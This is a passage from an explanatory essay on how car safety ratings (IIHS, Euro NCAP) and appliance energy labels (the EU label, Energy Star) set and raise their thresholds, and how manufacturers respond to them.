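Carmakers sometimes improve their cars before the award requires it. The original test of automatic emergency braking, in which a car has to brake by itself for a stationary car ahead, went no faster than 25 mph. IIHS found that this covered only a small fraction of the rear-end crashes the systems are meant to prevent, and that the systems were also preventing crashes at higher speeds on real roads. The systems were better than the test could show, the opposite of what happened on the passenger side. But IIHS could not tell which systems were better at higher speeds, because its test did not measure them there.

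The new version of the test runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph, and the car has to brake for a motorcycle and a semitrailer as well as a passenger car. In April 2024, only one of the first ten small SUVs tested earned a good rating (IIHS, 2024). More than 70% of 85 vehicles from model year 2025 earned an acceptable or good rating, although neither award required one that year. The test first counted towards the higher award in 2026, and more than 77% of the 2026 models tested by March earned an acceptable or good rating (IIHS, 2026).

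The improvement is probably smaller than the rise from one in ten to seven in ten suggests, because the first figure counts only good ratings and the second includes acceptable ones. Carmakers also had some incentive to improve, since IIHS was already publishing the ratings and Carrier Management (2025) had reported by June 2025 that the test would count from the following year. Still, individual models improved a great deal. The Mazda CX-5 went from poor in 2025 to good after its 2026 redesign, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026).

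There is little sign that carmakers hold back to keep the next threshold low, perhaps because of how IIHS chooses its tests. It identifies the types of crash that still kill people and designs tests around them. A carmaker that did badly on purpose would lose the award to its rivals, and the deaths that prompted the test would continue. Carmakers might still delay a change by all failing together, but this would be hard to arrange with so many brands competing for the award.

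Seat belt reminders improved even faster, though they weren't part of the award's criteria. The share of evaluated models with a good rating rose from 16% in 2022, when IIHS began rating reminders, to nearly three-quarters for the 2025 model year. A published rating may be enough when the fix is cheap. But the federal regulator was also preparing a rule that requires better reminders in all new cars, and carmakers may have been getting ready for it.

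### Criteria for 2027 and later

IIHS now plans to judge cars partly on how they influence the driver. In September 2025 it announced that it would add several features that do this to the criteria for its higher award by 2030 (IIHS, 2025). The first will be intelligent speed assistance, which detects when a driver exceeds the speed limit and gives a warning or intervenes. IIHS will publish its first ratings of these systems in 2027 and make them part of the award after that. Systems that monitor the driver's attention or detect alcohol or other impairment are to follow. In March 2026 Kidd, vice president of vehicle research at IIHS, called this a "new paradigm" for the award, with crash protection and crash avoidance as the baseline expected of every vehicle.

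The technologies for addressing speeding, inattention and impairment are at very different stages. Kidd reports that 48% of 2025 models had speed warnings as standard. But when IIHS first rated the safeguards against inattention in 14 partly automated driving systems, in March 2024, only one was acceptable. Researchers are still developing ways to detect impairment, including analysing the driver's breath, skin or eye movements.

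Drivers may also be able to switch these features off, which they cannot do with a crash structure. Systems that steer a drifting car back into its lane are the crash-avoidance feature drivers turn off most. In a 2017 survey of cars at dealers' service centres, IIHS found these systems switched on more often in General Motors and Volvo vehicles than in Fords and Hondas. In later on-road tests, the Chevrolet and Volvo systems that IIHS tried stepped in earlier and more gently than the Ford and Honda ones, which may make drivers more willing to tolerate them. A speed warning could likewise meet every requirement of a track test and still be so irritating that few people leave it on.

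Some evidence about use is encouraging. In a survey of more than 3,000 owners of Subarus with a driver-monitoring system, 86% said they kept it on for most or all drives. In New York City's public fleet, a system that actively limits speed cut the share of driving time spent more than 11 mph over the limit by 64%. But those drivers were city employees in city vehicles, and private owners may not accept a system that slows them down.

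## European crash-test stars: Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, tests new cars and gives them up to five stars for safety. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support it, and it published its first results in early 1997. Like IIHS, it cannot keep a car off the market.

Euro NCAP fixes its rules for three years at a time and announces changes well before they take effect, whereas IIHS can change its award criteria every year. A car needs a minimum score in every area to earn a given number of Euro NCAP stars, and the stars eventually expire.

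### Fixed periods and expiring ratings

Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) keeps the test and assessment protocols the same throughout each three-year rating period, currently 2026 to 2028. Carmakers take years to develop a model, so early notice of changes matters. *Euro NCAP to require selected physical controls for five-star rating from 2026* (Chan, 2024) reported one of the changes almost two years ahead.

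A fixed schedule like this one gives carmakers little reason to hold back on safety. They might still hope to influence the next period's rules by doing so, since Euro NCAP may consider current results when it writes them.

A rating stays valid for the rest of the period in which the car earned it, plus two more periods. Cars rated in early 2026 and in December 2028 therefore both keep their stars until the end of 2034, which is almost nine years for the first and about six for the second. Once a rating expires, Euro NCAP may assess the car again if it is still on sale.

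Carmakers can also lose a rating sooner. Every 12 months they must confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes would not have affected the result much. Euro NCAP suspends the rating if they fail to confirm this. Carmakers should also report a facelift (a partial redesign of an existing model) about four months before its release.

Euro NCAP accepts the carmaker's own test data for some versions of a car. A version with the steering wheel on the other side can share the original rating if the carmaker supplies results from a frontal test and a side test against a pole. This requires evidence for both layouts, but Euro NCAP has to trust much of the data, as IIHS does with the passenger-side tests that carmakers run for it.

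### How one weak stage limits the rating

The 2026 rules are the largest revision since Euro NCAP introduced its overall rating in 2009, according to Euro NCAP (2025). They divide the assessment into four stages, each worth 100 points:

- Safe Driving covers seat belt detection, monitoring of the driver's attention, and help with keeping to the speed limit.
- Crash Avoidance covers automatic braking and systems that keep the car in its lane.
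- Crash Protection covers the car's structure, belts and airbags, and the harm its front end does to pedestrians and cyclists.
- Post-Crash Safety covers emergency calls, information for rescuers, and how easily people can get out.

Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) sets the minimum score in each stage for each number of stars. The minimums for the first two stages rise within the period, on a schedule that Euro NCAP calls a "soft landing":

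| Stars | Safe Driving 2026 | Safe Driving 2027 | Safe Driving 2028 | Crash Avoidance 2026 | Crash Avoidance 2027–28 | Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety (each), all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

A car's star rating depends on the stage where it scores lowest relative to the required minimum. In September, Euro NCAP (2026) reported that the CUPRA Raval, a small electric car, scored 58 for Safe Driving, 66 for Crash Avoidance, and 91 and 95 for the other two stages with its standard equipment. The four scores average 77.5, and the last two are well above the 80 needed for five stars. The Raval got four stars because five also required 60 for Safe Driving and 70 for Crash Avoidance.

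A car that just misses the minimum score in one stage can sometimes make up the shortfall with up to five surplus points from a neighbouring stage. The Raval was four points short in Crash Avoidance and could have made these up from Crash Protection. But it was also two points short in Safe Driving, which can take points only from Crash Avoidance, where the Raval had no surplus. With an optional pack of safety equipment, its Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance scores rise to 72 and 77, and it earns five stars.

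Euro NCAP also limits how far good results can make up for a dangerous one within a stage. A car cannot get more than four stars, however many points it has, if a crash test gives a "red" result, the worst colour, for a body part covered by the rule, such as the driver's chest.

### How the Fiat Punto lost five stars

In 2005 the Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adults. In December 2017 Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it zero stars, which no car had received before. It scored 51% for adult protection, 43% for child protection, 52% for pedestrian protection and 0% for driver assistance.

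The Punto got no stars because it scored zero in the last area. Euro NCAP's *Fading Stars* (2017) explains that the car's other three scores were good enough for at least two stars, but a car needed some points in every area to get even one. The Punto's only standard driver aid was a seat belt reminder for the driver, which earned no points.

The Punto's five stars in 2005 covered only adult protection, while its 2017 rating combined four areas. Euro NCAP had also made its crash tests harder in between. Comparing the 51% with the 2005 result therefore does not show how the car itself had changed. Measuring that would require repeating the 2005 tests on a Punto built in 2017. Someone who had bought a Punto in 2005 still had roughly the protection they had paid for.

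The retest did show how far the Punto had fallen behind its rivals. Michiel van Ratingen, then Euro NCAP's secretary general, described it as "well past its best-before date". Euro NCAP pointed out that small cars such as the new Volkswagen Polo and Ford Fiesta had advanced safety technology as standard. The Punto's old five-star rating would have misled anyone choosing a new car in 2017.

Under the present validity rule, stars earned in 2005 would have expired by the end of 2013 at the latest. Expiry stops carmakers from advertising outdated results, but it doesn't show buyers how an old design compares with new ones. Age alone did not make a car lose stars, though. When Euro NCAP retested several facelifted models in 2017, most fell to three stars, but the Toyota Yaris kept all five.

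### The first results under the 2026 rules

Before the new rules, the ratings had little room left to rise. *InReview 2025* (2026), published by FIA Region I, a regional body of the international motoring federation, reports that 98% of the models tested in 2025 earned at least four stars. Euro NCAP reports that 18 of the 23 cars in one large round in November 2025 earned five.

Five stars are still common under the new rules so far. The first two cars tested, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both earned five in July 2026 (Euro NCAP, *A new benchmark for vehicle safety*, 2026). Three of the four cars in September's round did so with standard equipment. In November, nine of ten SUVs and similar cars earned five (Strubreiter, *SUV im Crashtest*, 2026). The exception was the Nissan Leaf, which lost its fifth star because it lacked radars, according to iMagazine's *Testy Euro NCAP* (2026). That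 makes 14 of 16 cars across the three rounds.

These cars may not be typical. Euro NCAP published a record 108 assessments in 2025, and some carmakers may have hurried weaker models through before the rules changed. Carmakers that were confident of doing well also had less reason to avoid the first rounds. But the soft landing probably matters more. The table below applies the minimums for 2028 to the scores from July and September, including the points that stages can borrow:

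| Car (standard equipment) | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety | Stars in 2026 | Stars with the 2028 minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeekr 7GT | 79 | 89 | 93 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| BMW iX3 | 73 | 83 | 86 | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Geely E2 | 79 | 72 | 86 | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Leapmotor B05 | 66 | 77 | 92 | 89 | 5 | 4 |
| Aion UT | 66 | 74 | 91 | 88 | 5 | 4 |
| CUPRA Raval | 58 | 66 | 91 | 95 | 4 | 3 |

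In 2028, only the Zeekr would keep five stars, and only by borrowing a point. BMW Group's *BMW iX3 achieves highest “five star” rating in first Euro NCAP test* describes the iX3 as having "comfortably" earned its rating. That is fair for 2026, when the car had 13 points to spare in Safe Driving, but it would be seven points short in 2028.

The schedule gives carmakers time to catch up, and many of these cars' successors will probably do better. But the iX3 keeps its five stars until 2034, while a rival that earns identical scores in 2028 will get four. A buyer comparing only the stars would wrongly conclude the iX3 was safer, even though both ratings came from the same three-year period.

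All six cars scored well above the five-star minimum in Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety. The differences between them came almost entirely from Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance. However, the best evidence from real crashes is about how well cars protect people once a crash happens.

### Injuries in real crashes

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, studied crashes between two cars on Swedish roads. They found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, measured by serious and fatal injuries.

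They used a method called paired comparison, which counts how often the driver of each car is hurt. Suppose there are 100 crashes between a rated car and some other car in which at least one driver is injured. In 20 of them both drivers are injured, in 30 only the driver of the rated car is, and in 50 only the other driver is. The relative risk is then

R = (both + only the rated car's driver) / (both + only the other driver) = (20 + 30) / (20 + 50) ≈ 0.71

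Drivers of the rated car were therefore about 29% less likely to be injured than the people they collided with. Researchers can calculate this ratio for two-star and five-star cars, each against the general mix of cars on the road, and compare the two.

The main advantage of a paired comparison is that both cars are in the same crash. If drivers of five-star cars tend to crash at lower speeds or on safer roads, a simple count of injuries would wrongly attribute the benefit to the car. In a paired comparison, a lower speed helps both drivers, so its effect largely cancels out. The researchers also don't need to know how far each car travels or how many harmless collisions go unreported.

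Researchers have to correct for weight separately, because the driver of the lighter car is worse off even if the two cars are equally well designed. If a 1,200 kg car and an 1,800 kg car meet head-on and end up moving together, the lighter car undergoes 60% of the combined change in speed and the heavier one 40%. The drivers may also differ. An older person is more easily injured than a younger one in the same crash, and a driver without a seat belt is in more danger whatever the car's rating.

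In a 2010 follow-up with the Swedish insurer Folksam, *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data*, Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall found that the risk of fatal injury was about 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, plus or minus 32 percentage points. The wide margin makes the size of the reduction very uncertain, but the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

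It is less clear how much of this difference is due to the ratings. As in the IIHS study of small overlap ratings, the better-rated cars tend to be newer. They may also have stronger steel, better seats and less rust, and they had to meet stricter laws. Some of these improvements would have come without the ratings, but carmakers may have made others to earn stars. The study is therefore good evidence that cars with more stars protect people better, but weaker evidence that Euro NCAP caused the difference. Comparing five-star and two-star cars launched in the same year would better isolate what the rating measures, though there may be too few such cars for a firm result.

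Paired comparison also misses much of what Crash Avoidance is meant to achieve. A crash that automatic braking prevents doesn't appear in the data. If the braking only reduces the speed of the collision, it helps both drivers and so barely changes the ratio. The Swedish results therefore support the part of the rating in which most new cars already do well. To find out whether a car with 80 points for Crash Avoidance has fewer crashes than one with 70, researchers would need to compare how often the two cars crash.

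### Pedestrian protection

For its first decade or so, Euro NCAP published a separate score for how badly a car would injure a pedestrian. These scores barely improved, while carmakers rapidly improved their star ratings for protecting adult occupants, which they advertised. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of the overall rating, with a minimum pedestrian score for each star level, and pedestrian scores began to rise.

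Publishing a rating had been enough to improve seat belt reminders in the US, even though IIHS didn't count them towards its award. One likely reason for the difference is cost, since a softer front end may require a redesigned bonnet, while a better reminder may need little more than new software. Another is that pedestrian protection doesn't benefit the person buying the car, so buyers had little reason to look up that score, and carmakers gained little from improving it until a poor score could lower a car's star rating. European legal requirements for pedestrian protection were also tightening in those years, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rating.

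The 2026 rules no longer treat pedestrian protection as a separate area. Protecting pedestrians and cyclists hit by the car is now worth 20 of the 100 points for Crash Protection, so a carmaker could offset a poor result with points from other tests. To discourage this, Euro NCAP gives a car that earns fewer than 10 of those 20 points nothing for braking for pedestrians and cyclists ahead of it, which is worth another 20 points in Crash Avoidance. The car could then score at most 80 in Crash Avoidance. From 2027, five stars will require at least 80, so the car would need full marks for everything else in that area or have to borrow points.

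### Cost and small cars

When Euro NCAP began in 1996, many carmakers argued that meeting its expectations would be neither practical nor affordable. This is Euro NCAP's own account, but later results make the objection look exaggerated.

Cost is a more serious problem for small cars, because a radar or camera raises the price of a cheap car by a larger percentage than that of a luxury car. Euro NCAP's compromise is the dual rating, with one rating for the basic version and another for the car with an optional safety pack, as with the CUPRA Raval. Euro NCAP would prefer the equipment to be standard but accepts that an optional pack keeps the car affordable. The pack must be available on its own, enough buyers must get it, and its features must become standard over time.

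Even with these conditions, people who can't afford the pack get less protection. The Geely E2, also a small electric hatchback, earned five stars with standard equipment in the same round as the Raval, so small size alone does not prevent a car from doing so. It is harder to tell from the ratings whether every carmaker could do this at the same price.

### Driver aids that annoy people

European drivers have complained about constant warnings and cars that interfere with the steering, and, like American drivers, they may switch these systems off. Euro NCAP's earlier ratings may have contributed to this by giving more weight to how well a system worked on a test track than to how pleasant it was to use every day.

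Since 2026 Euro NCAP has also assessed these systems on public roads. What Car?'s *First cars to tackle stricter Euro NCAP safety tests awarded five-star ratings* reports that testers drive each car at least 2,000 km to check how well it recognises speed limits and warns the driver. The iX3, driven through four countries, correctly recognised 86% of changes in the speed limit and had the right limit for 97% of the distance. Most of its mistakes must therefore have affected short stretches. The Zeekr's figures were 79% and 89%.

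Such a drive is harder to prepare for than a test track, because real signs are dirty, crooked or apply only in certain conditions. The XPENG X9, a luxury van, had trouble with speed limits that applied only in the rain or only to lorries, according to iMagazine's *Fizyczne przyciski wracają do łask. Euro NCAP punktuje obsługę kluczowych funkcji* (2026).

The testers also note false warnings and aggressive steering. In extraordinary cases, Euro NCAP can refuse to publish a star rating if a car's systems are too hard to accept. This depends on the judgement of particular test drivers, which makes it less predictable than a points score but probably harder to game. Richard Schram, Euro NCAP's technical director, told CarExpert that he expected the iX3 to do well because its systems were "only intervening when necessary" (*BMW iX3 to be among the first models subjected to tougher safety*).

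In response to complaints from drivers, Euro NCAP also wants the indicators, wipers, hazard lights, horn and emergency call to have their own buttons or switches, so that drivers don't have to look for them on a touchscreen. Euro NCAP's *Driver Controls Test Procedure* (2025) requires testers to assess the car in its factory settings and ignore any shortcuts an owner could program. Jervis (2026) reported in *They’re annoying, but car touchscreen controls won’t be banned* that climate and audio controls matter less because Euro NCAP does not consider them "time critical".

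Schram explained in Auto Express' *Touchscreen backlash* that physical controls are worth only five of the 100 points for Safe Driving, but Chan's later headline presented them as a requirement for five stars. The Audi Q7 and the iX3 scored 100% for these basic controls. The Zeekr and the X9 scored 20% and the Leapmotor B05 scored 0%, but all three still earned five stars.

So far, a carmaker can ignore this criterion with little effect on its rating. The rising minimums could change that, even if controls earn no more points than they do now. In 2026 the Leapmotor scored six points above the Safe Driving minimum, which is more than the controls are worth. The Zeekr, with 79 points, would be one short of the minimum for 2028, and a few ordinary switches might earn the missing point.

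## The European Union's energy label

When almost every new car earned four or five stars, Euro NCAP raised the scores required to earn stars. The European Union faced the same problem with its energy label for household appliances, but for years it took the easier approach of leaving the old grades unchanged and adding new ones above them.

The label sorts products into classes on a coloured scale, which originally ran from a dark green A to a red G. Dalli and Lotito, in *Revision of EU energy product legislation*, a June 2026 briefing for the European Parliament, trace it to a 1979 scheme that let each country decide whether to require labels. The EU made labels compulsory in the early 1990s, so a refrigerator manufacturer cannot legally keep a bad grade out of the shop, whereas a carmaker can ignore a crash-test award. The labels work alongside the EU's ecodesign rules, which ban the least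 efficient products.

As appliances improved, more and more of them qualified for class A. In 2010 the EU allowed three more classes, A+, A++ and A+++. No product lost its A, so the change did not hurt manufacturers, but the new classes soon filled up too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017), which now governs the label, states that in several product groups all or most products were in the top classes. Meanwhile, ecodesign rules were removing products in the lowest classes from the market. If such rules have removed everything below A+, a refrigerator marked A+ is among the least efficient on sale, although its grade looks excellent.

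### Why A+++ was a weak signal

On a scale from A to G, shoppers know without explanation that A is the best. The pluses removed this clarity because the highest class was A for some products and A+++ for others. Someone who had just looked at refrigerators might wrongly assume that the next appliance also had classes above A. The pluses also made large differences look small, since A+ and A+++ both look like excellent grades, while the difference between A and C is obvious.

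In a 2021 study of refrigerators, Corinne Faure, Marie-Charlotte Guetlein and Joachim Schleich found that people would pay more for a top-rated model under the new A to G label than under the old label, which people understood less well. The European Commission is the EU's executive and writes the detailed rules for each product. Its *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) cites this increase in what people would pay as evidence that the return to A to G worked. The researchers also found that showing both labels side by side did not raise what people would pay, so the benefit seems to depend on removing the old label.

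The Commission's own, much larger survey covered a different question, whether consumers understand and use the label. Its 20,073 respondents, from ten EU countries, had all bought at least one labelled product in the previous two years. More than 90% found the label easy or very easy to understand, and 62% had used the main energy information on it. Among recent buyers of appliances such as refrigerators and washing machines who had seen the label, around 90% said they had used it in choosing. The figure was 70% for televisions and monitors, probably because buyers also care about screen size and resolution.

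People may exaggerate how much a label influenced them, particularly when an interviewer has just asked about it. The survey also covered the new labels, so it cannot show how much better they work than the ones with pluses. The refrigerator study is more useful for that comparison, though it covers only one product.

### Returning to A to G

The 2017 regulation abolished the pluses and required the Commission to rescale every existing label to a scale of A to G. It also included rules to keep the new scale from filling up as the old one had. When the Commission introduces or rescales a label, it must set the classes so that it expects no product to be in class A at the start and most models to take at least ten years to get there. If the technology is developing quickly, the Commission must leave class B empty as well.

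Refrigerators were among the first products to move to the new scale. From November 2020, manufacturers supplied both the old and new labels with each refrigerator. The new scale took effect on 1 March 2021, and shops had 14 working days to swap the labels on display. A refrigerator labelled A+++ in February might now be a B or a C, even though it used exactly as much electricity as before.

Shoppers could not convert an old grade into a new one by a simple rule, because the EU often changes the test and the calculation along with the scale. The regulation therefore required governments to run information campaigns, which some struggled to do in early 2021 because of COVID-19 restrictions. In the Commission's survey, 63% of dealers found relabelling easy or very easy. Lighting manufacturers complained that it was hard to change labels on products already in transit.

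The regulation also says when the Commission must consider rescaling again. It has to review a label if it estimates that either of these conditions holds, and if it expects the technology to develop further:

- 30% of the units sold in the EU are in class A.
- 50% of the units sold are in classes A and B combined.

For example, if 20% of the refrigerators sold were in class A and another 35% in class B, the Commission would have to start a review, even though most of those sold were still below class A. It then has up to 36 months to finish the review and present it to a forum of governments and interest groups. If neither condition holds within eight years, the Commission must find out why the label has not worked. One possible reason is that the classes are too hard to reach.

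Manufacturers have little reason to hold back efficiency improvements under these rules, because the triggers for rescaling depend on the whole market and a new scale is years away.

The triggers are hard to apply because they depend on units sold, and the EU's product database, which lists about two million models, contains no sales figures. Two A-class models out of ten might account for 40% of sales if they are cheap and popular, or 5% if they are expensive. The Commission therefore usually needs data from elsewhere to tell whether it has to act.

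### How manufacturers responded

Washing machines reached the top of the new scale much faster than planned. Within six years of the 2019 revision, 90% of the models in the database were in class A, although the Commission was supposed to have drawn the classes so that even half would take at least ten years to get there. This figure counts registered models rather than sales, but sales have very likely passed the 30% trigger too.

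Manufacturers may have made rapid progress, or the Commission may have set the requirement for class A too low. Some manufacturers may also have had better designs ready before the new label rewarded them. The database doesn't show which of these happened, or how much electricity the machines use in people's homes.

Electronic displays, by contrast, have improved more slowly than the Commission expected, and a quarter of the models are in class G. The Commission thinks one reason may be that buyers and manufacturers prefer large screens and high resolutions. Light sources, refrigerating appliances and dishwashers have improved largely as planned.

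Some evidence suggests that the label changes what manufacturers offer. Anne Kesselring's 2025 study of the EU label found that it shifts consumers' choices, and that prices in the higher classes fall as more producers enter them. The International Energy Agency found in 2021 that efficiency requirements and labels generally make new models improve two or three times as fast as they otherwise would. That estimate is global and combines labels with legal minimums, so it does not isolate the effect of labels.

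Government subsidies have made the top classes even more valuable. If an EU country subsidises a labelled product, it must direct the money to the two highest classes that contain a significant number of products, or to even higher ones. The rule tightens without new legislation because the eligible classes move up as products improve. It stops working once nearly every product is in class A, as with washing machines, because almost any model then qualifies for the subsidy.

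Manufacturers have the same reason to stop just past a class boundary as the American refrigerator makers that Houde studied. This is less of a problem with seven classes than with a pass-or-fail award, because a manufacturer whose product has reached C can still aim for B.

Manufacturers can also get a product into a better class by exploiting the tolerance in authorities' checks. They declare their products' energy use themselves, and only boilers need certification by a third party. When an authority tests a declared figure, it allows some tolerance, which is meant to protect honest manufacturers from measurement error. Suppose class B requires at most 100 kWh a year and the tolerance is 10%. A manufacturer could then declare 100 kWh for a machine that uses 108 kWh, label it B and pass the check.

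In a joint exercise involving authorities from 24 countries, 43% of the 265 products tested in laboratories had energy performance problems even after allowing for the tolerance. The authorities had picked products they expected to perform badly, so the share among all products is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much.

Problems with labels and paperwork are more common. The same exercise found minor or major faults in the label display, the declaration of conformity or the technical documents for 82% of the products checked in shops and 97% of those checked online. Dalli and Lotito cite an earlier report, from 2020, by the European Court of Auditors, which found that 57% of products sold online had an incorrect label or none. A refrigerator without a label may still be efficient, but its seller has in effect left a compulsory scheme, and a poor grade does little harm to a manufacturer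 if online shoppers never see it.

Enforcement varies widely between countries. In 2024, authorities inspected 73,000 products in Germany and 24,000 in Ireland, but only 10 to 100 in some other countries. Most of these inspections were document checks. A laboratory test typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model, so a manufacturer that overstates its product's efficiency has a good chance of avoiding one.

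### Vacuum cleaners and the empty dust container

A product can also earn its grade honestly on a test that doesn't resemble ordinary use. The EU's label for vacuum cleaners relied on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, a British maker of bagless vacuum cleaners, challenged the label in court, arguing that the test overrated machines that lose suction or draw more power as they fill with dust. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the label because the Commission had not measured energy use in conditions as close as possible to those in a home.

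Suppose one vacuum cleaner uses 25 kWh a year if its container is always empty and 35 kWh if it is half full, while a rival uses 28 kWh either way. A test with an empty container gives the first machine the better grade, but the rival would use less energy in most homes. The first manufacturer may not have designed its machine for the test, but once the label exists, it has a reason to reduce energy use with an empty container and not with a half-full one. Carmakers similarly had no reason to strengthen the passenger side before IIHS tested it.

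The Commission needs test methods that are both reproducible and representative of real use, and improving one quality can worsen the other. Vacuum cleaner tests are easier to reproduce with an empty container than with dust, which varies between laboratories. A grade with legal consequences has to come out the same whoever runs the test. Euro NCAP can accept some inconsistency when its testers drive on public roads because carmakers take part voluntarily, whereas a manufacturer forced to display a bad energy grade is more likely to sue.

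The Commission was still preparing a replacement label for vacuum cleaners in June 2026. Buyers have had no label for more than seven years because one test condition was unrepresentative.

### Savings and delays

The European Commission estimates that ecodesign rules and energy labels together cut the average household's energy bills by about €317 in 2024, and that the saving will reach €480 by 2030. It attributes an average of 27% of the savings to the label, or roughly €86 in 2024. That share is hard to verify because nobody can observe what people would have bought without a label, and both policies act on the same products at the same time. It is plausible that ecodesign rules produce most of the savings, since their minimum standards also affect people who never look at labels.

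The Commission also concludes that slow revisions have reduced the policy's effect. By June 2026 it had revised six of the 15 product labels and introduced two new ones, for commercial refrigerators and for smartphones and tablets. The table compares the rescaling of existing labels with the deadlines for reviewing them.

| Product group | Review deadline | New label in use |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines, electronic displays | August 2018 | March 2021 |
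| Light sources | August 2018 | September 2021 |
| Tumble dryers | August 2023 | July 2025 |
| Ovens and range hoods, air conditioners, residential ventilation, professional refrigerated cabinets, local space heaters | August 2023 | In preparation in June 2026 |
| Central and other space heaters, water heaters, solid fuel boilers | August 2025 | In preparation in June 2026 |

The EU had reasons to give most heating products more time. Their label reserved the classes above A for renewable technologies, and the best fossil-fuel heaters could reach only A, so the pluses were useful to buyers. The market was also moving slowly. These reasons don't apply to the other late products.

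Each label needs its own legal act. The Commission studies the market, develops a test method, consults governments and interest groups, assesses the likely impact and publishes a draft for comment. It then notifies the World Trade Organization and consults national experts before adopting the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, can still object. The labels revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication. Later labels have tended to take longer, partly because of court cases, the pandemic, the 2022 energy crisis and work on the product database.

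If a review of the washing machine label began at the end of 2026 and took as long as the last one, the new rules would come out around 2031 and reach shops later still. Until then, a manufacturer whose machine is already in class A cannot earn a better grade by improving it. Inspectors can deal with false declarations, and better tests can deal with unrepresentative conditions, but neither can restore the incentive to improve. The system's triggers are sensible, but this delay is its main weakness.

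Delay can also make the next scale fill up sooner. Suppose the average energy use of a product group falls by 3% a year and the Commission bases the new classes on data that are five years old when the label appears. Average energy use will have fallen by 14% by then, so products will start much closer to the top than the Commission intended. In 2020, the Court of Auditors found that labels may no longer reflect technological progress by the time they apply. It also found that the Commission had held up finished rules to adopt them in a larger package, and recommended adopting each one when it is ready.

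Some of the slowness comes from making the label compulsory across the whole EU. A government that forces companies to display a grade owes them notice, consultation and a chance to object. But these safeguards do not require every product to go through the whole procedure. The EU could in principle set out in advance how the class limits will rise, as Euro NCAP does with its minimum scores, and use the full procedure only for changes to the test.

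The procedure for updating the tyre label is even more cumbersome, because the label's technical details are set out in a separate law. The Commission cannot update the classes for fuel efficiency, wet grip or noise by itself, so Parliament and the Council have to amend the law each time. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) acknowledges that the tyre label is out of date as a result.

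### The 2026 reform

The proposal would let the Commission update the whole tyre label, as it already updates labels for appliances. Tyres Europe, the manufacturers' association, opposes rescaling, citing the cost of new labels and stock management, and argues that enforcing the current rules should come first. Its technical objection about measurement uncertainty also deserves an answer, because if two laboratories' results for the same tyre can differ by more than the width of a class, narrower classes would partly reflect chance.

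Most of the proposal aims to simplify the rules. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), manufacturers had to supply a printed label with each of an estimated 375 million products sold in 2023, not counting lights and tyres. Many buyers see that label only when they open the box at home. The proposal would end the general requirement to supply one with every unit, though shops would still have to display labels and could ask for printed ones. The Commission expects the reform to save businesses and authorities up to €125 million a year in administrative costs.

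The proposal would keep the current triggers for rescaling appliances and the 36 months for the review study. ECOS, a coalition of environmental groups, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, want the remaining products to move to the new scale faster. Retailers want more time to sell old stock, and the proposal would largely give it to them. For 12 months after a rescaling, dealers could sell units that came with only the old label, instead of having to replace the labels on display within 14 working days.

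This would reduce waste and paperwork, but it could undermine the new scale just as buyers are learning it. For a year, a shop might display an old-stock air conditioner marked A+++ next to a newly delivered one that is equally efficient but marked C. Most shoppers would presumably think the first was better, so its manufacturer would benefit from having shipped early.

When ecodesign rules ban all products in the lowest classes, the label is currently supposed to show those classes in grey. The Commission also proposes to drop this requirement because it has proved difficult to implement. Buyers would then have no sign that an E, for instance, was the worst grade still legally on sale.

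The Commission would report every four years on how many enforcement checks each country carries out and what penalties it imposes, with the first report due by July 2032. National authorities would still do the checking, and the proposal includes no new money for their laboratory tests. Public comparison may embarrass the countries that inspect a few dozen products a year, but that will take a long time.

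The Council agreed its negotiating position in November, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens energy and tyre labelling rules, targets supply chain accountability* (2026) reported. The Council would shorten the general period for selling products with old labels to four months. The 12-month period would apply only to discontinued products and products from suppliers that have closed down, with possible extensions for some product groups. The Council would also let the Commission rescale the tyre label, but only after an impact assessment and a consultation, two of the steps that already slow changes to appliance labels.

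## Energy Star and Japan's Top Runner: thresholds set from the market

The EU's triggers determine when the Commission reviews an energy label, but not where the new classes begin. Energy Star, the American label for efficient products, works similarly. Once enough products qualify, officials consider a stricter requirement and choose its level. Japan's Top Runner programme instead sets its requirement by starting from the most efficient product on sale.

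Energy Star is a voluntary award that each model either earns or doesn't. Top Runner is a legal duty that applies to each manufacturer's average, so a company can offset an inefficient model with an efficient one.

### How Energy Star's requirement changes

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs Energy Star. According to the program's website, the EPA generally considers revising a product category's criteria once certified products reach 50% of the market. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* explains that, for home appliances, a 2009 agreement also allows a review every three years or at a market share of about 35%. Earlier reviews suit appliances because people keep them for many years, so an outdated label has lasting effects.

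When deciding whether to act on the trigger, the EPA also considers changes in the legal minimum, advances in technology, the supply of products, and whether buyers actually save energy. If it goes ahead, it studies the market, consults manufacturers and others, and chooses a new requirement. Two of its principles limit how strict the requirement can be. Buyers must recover any extra cost through lower bills within a reasonable time, and more than one manufacturer must offer the necessary technology. The EPA usually announces the new requirement a year before it takes effect, and models that fall short then lose the label.

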